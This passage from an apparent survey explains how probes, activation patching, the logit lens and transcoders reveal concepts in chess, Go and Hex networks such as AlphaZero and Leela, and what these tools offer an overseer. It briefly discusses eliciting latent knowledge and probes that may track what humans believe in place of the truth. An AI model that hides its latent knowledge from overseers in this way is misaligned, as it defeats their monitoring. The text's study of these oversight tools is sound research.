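over $N=100{,}000$ positions, where $c_n$ is the concept's true value in position $n$. The first term is the probe's average squared error. The penalty, whose size depends on $\lambda$, pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to make do with a small share of the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, the probe converts the weighted sum into a probability.

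They then scored each probe on 30,000 positions that they had kept out of training:

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m\big(c_m-g(\mathbf{z}_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m\big(c_m-\bar{c}\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. Yes-or-no concepts use a similar scale, where random guessing scores 0 and 75 percent accuracy scores 0.5.

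A high probe score means little without a baseline. Every one of these concepts is a function of the board, which is the network's input, so the input already contains all the information and a layer can only make it easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes directly on the input, to see how much the layers helped. In another control, they replaced the concept with random numbers to check that a probe with so many weights could not fit arbitrary values.

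*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) had made the general case for controls of this second kind. A powerful enough probe can learn a concept for itself from activations that don't represent it in any useful sense. To control for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real concept, which gives a measure called selectivity. In their survey of methods for studying networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues also advise researchers to use the simplest probe they can.

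### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took most of their general concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation function. These include material, mobility, king safety, threats and the total score. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, mostly for specific features such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

Probes recovered many of these concepts from the trained network. After ten layers, they predicted Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75. They also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy in deeper layers. This suggests that the network takes account of at least one future move before the tree search begins. Mechanistic studies have since tested this possibility causally.

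The natural abstractions hypothesis passes this test, though the test is fairly easy. Programmers wrote Stockfish's features to help predict who will win, and AlphaZero's value head learns to predict the same thing. It would have been surprising if the network had done this well without anything resembling material or king safety.

McGrath and colleagues also probed copies of the network saved at intervals over a million training steps to see when each concept appeared. As a second check on the order, they predicted the value head's output from six Stockfish concepts and tracked how the weight on each concept changed during training. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor, compared how the copies played. He received 100 games from each of three pairings of successive copies and gave his opinion before seeing the other results.

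| Training step | Concepts in the network | First moves | Kramnik's view of the play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict the value head's output | All about equally likely | Crude grasp of material; loses out in complicated exchanges |
| 32,000 | King safety, mobility and threats begin to matter; many probes start to improve | The usual human choices catch on from about 25,000 | Solid on material; overrates its own attacks |
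| 64,000 | $r^2$ for Stockfish's total score exceeds 0.75 | Standard openings in place | Better at king safety; sacrifices material for long-term attacks |
| 128,000 | Piece values approach the textbook ones | Slow refinement | Judges well which attacks will succeed |

Human beginners also learn about material first. The agreement between Kramnik and the probes is some of the best evidence in the study, because he judged the moves of the whole program, including its search, while the probes measured only the network's activations.

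Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before slower positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and successive copies played 1,000 games from each set. The copy from step 64,000 was 365 Elo points stronger than the copy from step 32,000 in the sharp openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. Between steps 64,000 and 128,000, the gains were 152 and 123 points. With this many games, the 22-point difference in the first comparison could be due to chance. The 29-point difference in the second probably isn't, but it comes from only ten openings of each kind.

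AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones. In recorded games from before 1800, White almost always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players took up other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also settled on different favourites. Against the Ruy Lopez, two of four runs gave about 90 percent probability to the Berlin defence, while the other two gave it less than 8 percent and preferred the traditional reply. Kramnik and his co-authors see little theoretical difference between the two replies. When they repeated the probing on a second training run, however, the concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. Knowing which concepts such a network contains would therefore not tell an overseer which of two good moves it will choose.

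### The concepts that probes predicted badly

Some concepts scored poorly at every layer, and a few scored close to zero. Many of these were about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect the cause is their penalty on the probe's weights, which limits how many activations the probe can use. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a concept about pawns tends to be spread over more activations than the penalty allows.

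A low score can reflect the probe's limits rather than the network's. For example, the difference between the two sides' piece counts is an exact weighted sum of the network's inputs, so a probe without a penalty could compute it perfectly from the raw board. The penalized probe could predict it only after training had gathered the information into fewer of the network's activations.

Probes predicted Stockfish's overall threat score rather poorly but did well on specific threats, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. The overall score combines which threats exist with a judgement of how much each is worth. AlphaZero may represent the same threats but weight them differently, in which case no probe would match Stockfish's score closely.

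McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe of AlphaZero's network was furthest from the Stockfish total score it was trained to predict. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because its search always plays such exchanges out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe's errors in these positions reflected a real feature of the board that Stockfish's score left out. In the terms of the SmartVault example, the probe behaved a little more like a direct translator than its training labels required. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the researchers tried, so they did not select it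 for its neat result.

Probe accuracy for threats and material imbalance (which combinations of pieces each side has) rose in the early layers of the trained network and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities as intermediate results, which later layers either discard or store in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

### Hex and Go

Hex allows a more direct test of whether an agent uses what a probe finds. The players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-type agent for nine patterns that Hex players teach to beginners. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces that their owner can always connect, whichever of the two cells between them the opponent fills. As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells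 of every board in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns. For most patterns, probes did better on the real boards than on the rearranged ones.

For each useful pattern, they then built 100 positions that the agent could win only by using it. By the end of training, the agent could use all of these patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests. This may be because a wasted move does not change the result of a game that is already decided. A concept that helps people is not always much use to an agent rewarded only for winning.

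The agent also began to pass these tests before the probes began to improve. Lovering and colleagues think the tree search discovers a pattern first and the network learns it later by imitating the search. If so, a probe of the network can miss a concept that the whole program already uses.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used human commentary to define Go concepts. It collected about 10,000 games that volunteer reviewers had annotated move by move, and trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain a given Go term. This method can test for concepts such as *sente* (roughly, the initiative) that are almost impossible to define with a rule. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment does not, so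 guessing scores 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, scored 0.91, and the average was about 0.7. Go terms scored clearly higher than a control group of ordinary words.

Not all of these scores reflect deep knowledge. *Fuseki*, the word for the opening phase, scored about 0.85, but a probe could achieve most of that score by detecting how empty the board is. Scores for individual words had a correlation of 0.97 between the network that learned by imitating human games and ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play. ELF OpenGo scored slightly higher on most terms. Learning without human games did not make the network harder to interpret, at least for the concepts that reviewers mention.

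### Do the late layers become alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper. They probed a chess transformer with 270 million parameters for six concepts, including control of the centre, open files and diagonals, and knight outposts (squares deep in the opponent's position where a pawn protects a knight). In the early layers, their best probes were up to about 85 percent accurate. By layer 15, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They infer that the late layers, which they credit with the network's strong play, drift towards "alien representations".

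The network's training makes it a poor example of what self-play produces. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained it on positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). Stockfish 16 scored every legal move in those positions, and the network learned to predict the scores. It plays without search and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. If its late layers are alien, they became so by copying Stockfish's judgements, so the result is weak evidence about AlphaZero.

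The late layers also prepare the network's output. Given a position and a possible move, the network outputs which of 128 ranges the chance of winning falls into. Layer 15 is very near this output, since the network has 16 layers according to Ruoss and colleagues (18 according to Lomasov and colleagues). Once the network has taken a knight outpost into account in its estimate, it no longer needs to represent the outpost separately. McGrath and colleagues explained the same kind of drop in AlphaZero this way.

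In the other studies, different concepts were easiest to read in different layers. Checkmate threats became easier to read all the way through AlphaZero's network. In Hex, patterns that could win the game at once were clearest in the last layers, and those that mattered only in the long run in the middle layers. The Go terms from human comments were easiest to read in late layers. Lomasov and colleagues tested only long-term positional concepts, which seem the most likely to fade before the output.

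The information may also be there in another form. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how researchers tried to read the contents of the 64 squares from the activations of a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes had high error rates, but small neural networks used as probes reduced the error rate to 1.7 percent. Linear probes also succeeded in later work. Stopping after the first attempt could have led researchers to conclude wrongly that the network didn't represent the board.

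One of the three probes Lomasov and colleagues used was a small neural network, and its accuracy also fell in the late layers. This probe received the activations for the whole input sequence, including those that the logistic regression used, so in principle it could have matched the regression by ignoring the rest. But on standard chess it scored 12 to 17 points lower than the regression. Its low scores must therefore come partly from the difficulty of training it, so they cannot show that the information was missing.

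They also report no control, such as a probe on the raw input or on an untrained network, so the high scores in layer 2 may show only that the board is still easy to read there. The drop also doesn't support their claim that a network becomes less human-like as it gets stronger, because all the layers belong to one network with one playing strength. A claim like Olah's, that concepts become alien beyond human level, is about networks of different strengths.

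Their other experiment used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start and so makes memorized openings useless. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. According to the abstract, accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 percent when probes trained on standard chess classified these positions. The paper's table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. The drop could also have occurred because the probes learned something peculiar to standard positions. Training new probes on Chess960 did not consistently help, but five-fold cross-validation left only 192 positions to train each one, very few for a probe with about 1,000 weights.

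In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested for memorization by training a similar but weaker transformer on standard chess and having it play Chess960. It made legal moves 99.4 percent of the time, and its Lichess rating was 1571, against 1550 in standard chess. But in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. They suggest the results differ because people also lose their memorized openings in Chess960, while Stockfish's search works equally well in both games. The network seems to depend on familiar patterns to some extent, but much of what it learned carries over to Chess960.

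### What a probe gives an overseer

An overseer who can name a concept and label examples of it can use a probe to get a signal with little effort, without relying on the system's own account of itself. In chess, someone unsure about a quiet-looking position could check whether the network represents a checkmate threat there. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for early warnings like this and for suggesting what to examine more closely, but not for judging whether a system is safe.

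A probe's signal is least certain in the cases where the overseer most needs it. A probe learns from cases that people or their programs can label, and the Chess960 results show that its accuracy can fall on less familiar cases. It may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with the concept in the training positions. In language models, a probe meant to detect what is true may also turn out to be a "human simulator", which detects what a human would believe is true.

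A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. To test this, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, the network probably relied on that information. If it doesn't, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. McGrath and colleagues add that editing activations can push a network into states it never reaches in normal play, where its behaviour is little evidence of how it normally works. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses no probes and instead measures which Stockfish concepts would increase if the moves favoured at each layer were played.

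Probes also cannot find a concept that nobody thought to test, however long the list is. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 concepts to study Maia-2, a chess network that imitates players of different skill levels, but people had to define all 172. McGrath and colleagues looked beyond such lists by breaking AlphaZero's activations down into 36 recurring patterns per layer, 720 in all, without reference to any human concept. They could interpret some patterns, such as one in the third layer that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Some of these may be machine-only concepts, but others could result from choosing the wrong number of patterns.

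## Mechanistic studies: what a network computes and what its move leaves out

Mechanistic studies go further than probes by changing activations partway through a computation to test which information the network uses. This is fairly easy in Leela's recent networks, which are transformers with separate activations for each of the 64 squares in every layer, so researchers can change one square's activations and leave the rest alone. Most of these experiments examine the policy network without tree search, so the network chooses its move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

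### Activation patching

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, whether a chess-playing network looks ahead or only recognises promising patterns. In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. The network could prefer the knight move because it represents the rook's later move, or just because the position resembles others in which such a knight move was good.

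Activation patching helps to separate these explanations. The researchers first run the network on the puzzle. They then run it on an altered position, for example with one pawn added or removed so that the combination no longer works. Finally they run the original puzzle again, but overwrite the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and let the remaining layers finish. If the winning move now gets a much lower probability, the network needed the information on that square. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect as a drop in log odds,

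$$E=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$$

where $p$ is the winning move's probability without the patch and $\tilde p$ its probability with the patch.

The choice of altered position matters because a large change would disturb everything at once. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker Leela network. The weaker network presumably also has simple pattern recognition, so simple pattern recognition should mostly fail to detect these changes.

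### Look-ahead in a single pass

They applied the method to about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy network solves and the weaker network does not. In early layers the altered square matters most, since nothing else in the input differs. In late layers the first move's destination matters most, because the policy head uses it to compute that move's score. Surprisingly, the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) also has a large effect in the middle layers. Patching that square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the other squares lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

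This information has to get from h4 to g6 before it can affect the choice of first move. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between squares, and one of Leela's 360 heads often carries it from the third move's destination to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues cut this link by setting one of about 1.5 million attention weights to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, that lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5. Cutting the same head's 4,095 other links together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the third move's destination from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random parameters.

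Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves and seem to compute what the third move would achieve. In longer puzzles, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the third move's destination square. The log odds of the winning first move then fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases.

In these puzzles the network represents a future move and uses it, as the probe for checkmate threats had suggested about AlphaZero. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary play, because the filtering left only hard puzzles. In 83 percent of them the opponent replies on the square where the first piece has just landed, usually by capturing it, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle and could not describe the exact algorithm. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of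 chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers several lines, though the network's behaviour varies a great deal from position to position.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, tests whether a network that computes a winning line also plays it. It studies the same Leela network with another tool, the logit lens. The policy head normally reads the activations only after the last layer. The logit lens gives it the activations from an earlier layer, with the contributions of all later layers set to zero, which produces the move probabilities of a network that stops early.

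These early readouts can play chess, though not well. In a tournament between them, the readout from layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14) had an Elo rating of 1,082 and the one from layer 13 had 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the full network. The ranking of moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers, rather than converging on it gradually.

In some puzzles, the winning move is the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles forgotten if the network also favours the rest of the winning line after the first move is played. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The filters select for difficulty, so forgetting is less common than this ratio suggests. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles,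 the network solved 88.6 percent, and the study's other percentages imply that about 450 were forgotten.

In the filtered set, 87.3 percent of forgotten solutions contain a sacrifice. The filters favour sacrifices, but even in the general set, 57 percent of forgotten puzzles involve one, compared with 26 percent of solved puzzles. The network usually replaces the winning move, typically a check or a capture, with a quiet one. Nearly half of the lines it rejects end in checkmate.

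In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the policy head's choice. The two heads are still consistent about the puzzle position itself, where the policy head chooses a wrong move and the value head estimates the chance of winning at only 21.6 percent on average. For the position after the correct move, the value head's average estimate is 75.6 percent.

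### One forgotten puzzle

In one of these puzzles, Black can force checkmate in two turns by capturing on f1 with the queen, which also gives check. The table shows the probability of four moves at different depths of the network, and the value head's estimate of Black's chance of winning after each move. All figures are percentages.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output | Chance of winning after the move |
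|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 45.7 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 | 99.8 |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 | 0.3 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 0.2 |

The mating move already ranks first at layer 0, but that layer is unlikely to have found the mate, because four queen captures share 98 percent of the probability and three of them lose. The mating move becomes clearly more probable than the others at layer 12, which contains the look-ahead link that Jenner and colleagues cut. The last two layers then reverse this preference, and the network retreats its queen to c8, which loses. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the look-ahead link in this puzzle, the mating move's final probability fell from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, so look-ahead was still supporting that move even though the network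 did not choose it.

The high early probability makes the word "forgotten" questionable, because a weak readout that favours captures will pick many winning captures by luck, and 77.9 percent of the forgotten solutions start with a capture. To check for this, the researchers repeated the patching experiments on forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect. They then took 2,068 puzzles in which they had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single look-ahead link removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all the head's other links. Also cutting a matching link in a second head raised the figure to 44.4 percent.

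These percentages are lower bounds, since the information can take other routes through the network. They make it hard to dismiss forgotten puzzles as luck. But in many of these puzzles, the intermediate layer may still have had the right move for a shallow reason, without having worked out the full solution.

### Why the last layers change the move

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to caution. Giving up a queen is a mistake in most positions, so a bias against it helps the network on average but fails in the rare position where the sacrifice wins. They call this bias a "safety prior", where "safety" means safe play in chess.

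Their first piece of evidence is how much each Stockfish concept $c$ would change on average if the program picked its move from the probabilities at layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$. Late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and put less weight on creating threats.

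The stronger evidence comes from steering, or adding a fixed direction to the activations while the network runs. The researchers found the direction that, on average over 10,000 positions from ordinary games, most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then shifted every square's activations in the opposite direction after layer 13. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. In the general set, steering gained 519 puzzles and lost 129, raising the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.5 percent. Steering in random directions helped much less.

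However, the same steering solved 34.4 percent of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved without it. The logit lens had found no answer to recover in those puzzles, so at least part of the benefit comes from making the network more aggressive on puzzles that reward aggression. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their four safety-related concepts just stand in for checks, captures and sacrifices. Three of them steered the network better than that explanation would predict. Caution is probably a large part of the cause, but the study doesn't identify the mechanism. Other Leela networks also forget solutions, but the researchers tested the cause in only one network.

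### What happens when search is added

Leela normally combines its network with tree search. Sandmann and colleagues gave the engine different search budgets and counted how often it played the correct first move. They also tested a version whose search used move probabilities from the network's second-to-last layer.

| Puzzles | Move probabilities from | 1 position | 8 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
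| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

Search recovers almost all the forgotten solutions because it tries the move and gets the value head's estimate of the resulting position, where the win is usually clear. A low probability from the policy head only delays when search tries the move. The complete program would therefore miss very few of these puzzles with a normal amount of search time, so forgetting them is a weakness of the network more than of the program.

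The search also helps to rule out the explanation that Leela's training reinforces the wrong move in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. Training on such positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, but they were probably absent from the training games.

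### Latent knowledge without a motive

The last layers of Leela's network apply a heuristic that works on average but in some positions outweighs a better answer from an earlier layer. This differs from the usual worry in ELK, a human simulator, because the policy head was not trained to please a human judge and its training gave it no incentive to hide a checkmate. Finding this kind of mismatch in a more general system would therefore not be evidence of deception.

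Sandmann and colleagues could identify forgotten solutions because they already knew the correct answers. An overseer without those answers would see only that two layers disagree, and trusting the earlier layer would be a bad policy. Switching to the second-to-last layer's top move would gain about 3,800 correct answers on the forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 on the solved ones. In whole games, the readout from that layer plays about 600 Elo points worse than the full network.

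An overseer would do better to use the value head. They could make each legal move on a board, get the value head's estimate for each resulting position, and compare the estimates with the policy head's choice. This check requires no prior knowledge of the solution, and in 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles it would favour the correct move over the one the network chose. But it relies on the value head being right about the next position. In 49 forgotten puzzles even the training search missed the solution, mostly because the value head wrongly rated the position after the winning move as lost. The check also relies on the rules of chess to determine exactly what position follows each move, and the effects of a business plan or a medical treatment are much harder to predict exactly.

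*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that such a bias may be harder to correct in language models trained to reason in text. Developers sample complete chains of reasoning and reward those that reach a correct answer, so there is nothing to reward if a bias keeps the model from ever sampling a correct chain. Leela's search, by contrast, can reach an unlikely move and then raise its estimate of that move. The paper bases this argument on how the training methods work, and its experiments are all on chess.

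### Tracing a whole decision

Patching and the logit lens work best when researchers already have a guess about what to look for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to break down everything a network computes. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network that solves 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

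Each layer of BT4 has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward module, which processes each square separately. For every module, Lin and colleagues trained a replacement that approximates its output as a sum of simpler parts, called features. The replacement for a feed-forward module is a transcoder:

$$\mathbf{z}=\text{Top-}K(W_E\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_E),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_D\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_D$$

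The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the module's input at one square, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ approximates the module's output, and $\mathbf{z}$ lists how active each feature is. There are 16,384 features per module, but Top-$K$ keeps only the 30 most active on each square and sets the rest to zero, so the list is short enough for a person to read. The replacement for an attention module works similarly, and its features also show which other squares the information came from.

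The researchers interpreted a feature by looking at the squares where it was most active, then checked their interpretation with a rule. One first-layer feature, for example, is active only on the opponent's knights. To trace a move, they switched off features one at a time in the original network, kept those whose removal changed the move's probability most, and recorded which of these affected one another. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

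The replacements account for more than 60 percent of the variance in every module's output, with the lowest figures for attention in the middle layers. These figures measure how closely each replacement copies its module. People understand a smaller share, because some of the replacements' features have no known meaning. Each pathway also covers only one move. The pathways for the network's two leading moves share about 7 percent of their features on average, so a trace of the chosen move leaves out most of the features that supported the alternative.

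Lin and colleagues examined one of BT4's rare failures. White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and gives a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Parts of the pathway make sense to a chess player. Some features encode that White's bishop on d3 also attacks h7. Another marks the squares that Black's rook defends, which don't include h7. When the researchers activated this feature on h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability of the checkmating move fell to 9.3 percent.

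White's own pawn on g2 caused the mistake, though it has no part in the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the mating move to 91.7 percent. Leaving it in place but switching off the one feature that detects it raised the move to 90.6 percent. Lin and colleagues think the pawn leads the network to overrate defensive considerations. That fits the caution in forgotten puzzles and comes from a different network and method, but it is based on only one position.

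The trace locates this mistake better than it explains it. Switching off the pawn feature had raised the probability of the checkmating move by 62 percentage points, but when the researchers directly changed two of the intermediate features in their account, move probabilities shifted by only 2 to 4 points. Most of the pawn feature's influence must therefore pass through steps they did not identify.

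Many of the named features also have loose descriptions. One feature is described as marking checks that lose the player a rook or queen. That rule holds on 71.5 percent of the squares where the feature is active, but the feature is active on only 11.6 percent of the squares where the rule holds, so it probably detects something narrower. In a harder position, where BT4 correctly finds a sacrifice, the pathway reflected several considerations a grandmaster might have but did not explicitly represent how White's knights work together on c3.

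Some of the features that nobody can interpret may represent concepts that humans lack, but Lin and colleagues list other possible causes, including errors in the replacement layers and ideas too complex for a single feature to capture.

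## Teaching experiments: whether people can learn concepts only the machine has

Another way to find out whether a network has concepts that people lack is to try teaching them to people. Schut and colleagues tried to teach four chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero. They define a concept partly by whether one agent can pass it to another. They posted a first account in 2023, and the journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

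### Finding candidate concepts

People can't label examples of a concept they don't have, so researchers can't train an ordinary linear probe to find it. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's tree search instead of labels. In any position, the search rates one continuation above the others. If a concept influences that choice, it should be more strongly present along the top-rated continuation than along the others.

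The researchers first looked for positions where a machine-only concept might matter. As Schut (2025) describes in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, they had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from varied openings. They then compared two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, and kept 3,974 positions in which the two preferred different moves and the choice changed the stronger version's evaluation. Both versions already played better than any human, so a concept found only in the stronger one was a reasonable candidate for one that humans lack.

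For each position, they looked for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}\ \ge\ \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde{T}$$

$\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}$ is the list of activations in one layer after $t$ moves of the favoured continuation, which is $T$ moves long. $\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j}$ is the corresponding list for a worse continuation that branches off at move $j$, and $\tilde{T}$ is the latest branching point. The product $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$ is a position's score on the concept, so the inequalities require the favoured continuation to score at least as high as the worse ones at every step. In practice they need a positive margin, because a vector of zeros satisfies them as written. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the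 inequalities point the other way.

The L1 norm, $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimizing it keeps irrelevant information out of the concept, much as the penalty on McGrath and colleagues' probes limited how many activations they could use. Suppose one activation tracked how many squares White's rooks could reach and was higher along the favoured continuation at every step, while the other 16,383 were higher at some steps and lower at others. The resulting vector would tend to put its weight on that activation.

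Schut and colleagues first tested the method on human concepts, for which they had labels. In the last layer that the policy and value heads share, the inequalities held for 99 percent of new positions when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, 92 percent when it was a theme from a standard set of strategic puzzles, and 76 percent when it was one of Stockfish's concepts. Adding a theme's vector to the activations also made the network solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions.

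### Two filters

Many of the vectors from AlphaZero's games probably represented known ideas or fit only a single position. To remove these, the researchers first checked whether each concept could help another network. They collected prototypes of the concept, which are other positions where the favoured continuation scores higher on $\mathbf{v}$ than a worse one. They then chose an early copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program's first choice in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained this copy to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

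In Schut and colleagues' examples, the pupil was the copy of AlphaZero from training step 16,000, around the stage at which Kramnik had seen only a crude grasp of material. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the finished program on new prototypes about as often as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the pupils trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may have been good training material in general as well as examples of one concept.

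This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The paper attributes the loss to the rule for choosing a pupil, so the figure should not be read as the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are unteachable. A concept that even the early copies had already learned would presumably also be removed.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and computed a set of basis directions for each collection of activations. They then measured how well $k$ directions from each set could reconstruct the concept vector:

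$$\text{novelty}_k(\mathbf{v})=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^{h}_i\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^{a}_i\Big\rVert^2$$

The $\mathbf{u}^{h}_i$ come from human games and the $\mathbf{u}^{a}_i$ from AlphaZero's. The score is positive if AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better than human games do, and a concept had to score above zero for every $k$ tested. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, leaving about 1.7 percent of the original number. If the search produced one candidate per position in each of the two layers it covered, about 140 concepts survived. The grandmasters saw 13, which fits Schut's remark that the experiments with people covered a tenth of the concepts found.

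The novelty score compares recorded games, so it could count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but rarely play it, for instance because it takes too long to calculate at the board. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's games, which biases the comparison in AlphaZero's favour. The overall difference between the two sets of games was modest. In the last shared layer, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human positions spanned 7,857.

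### The queen move to c1

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened Black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 so that its pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

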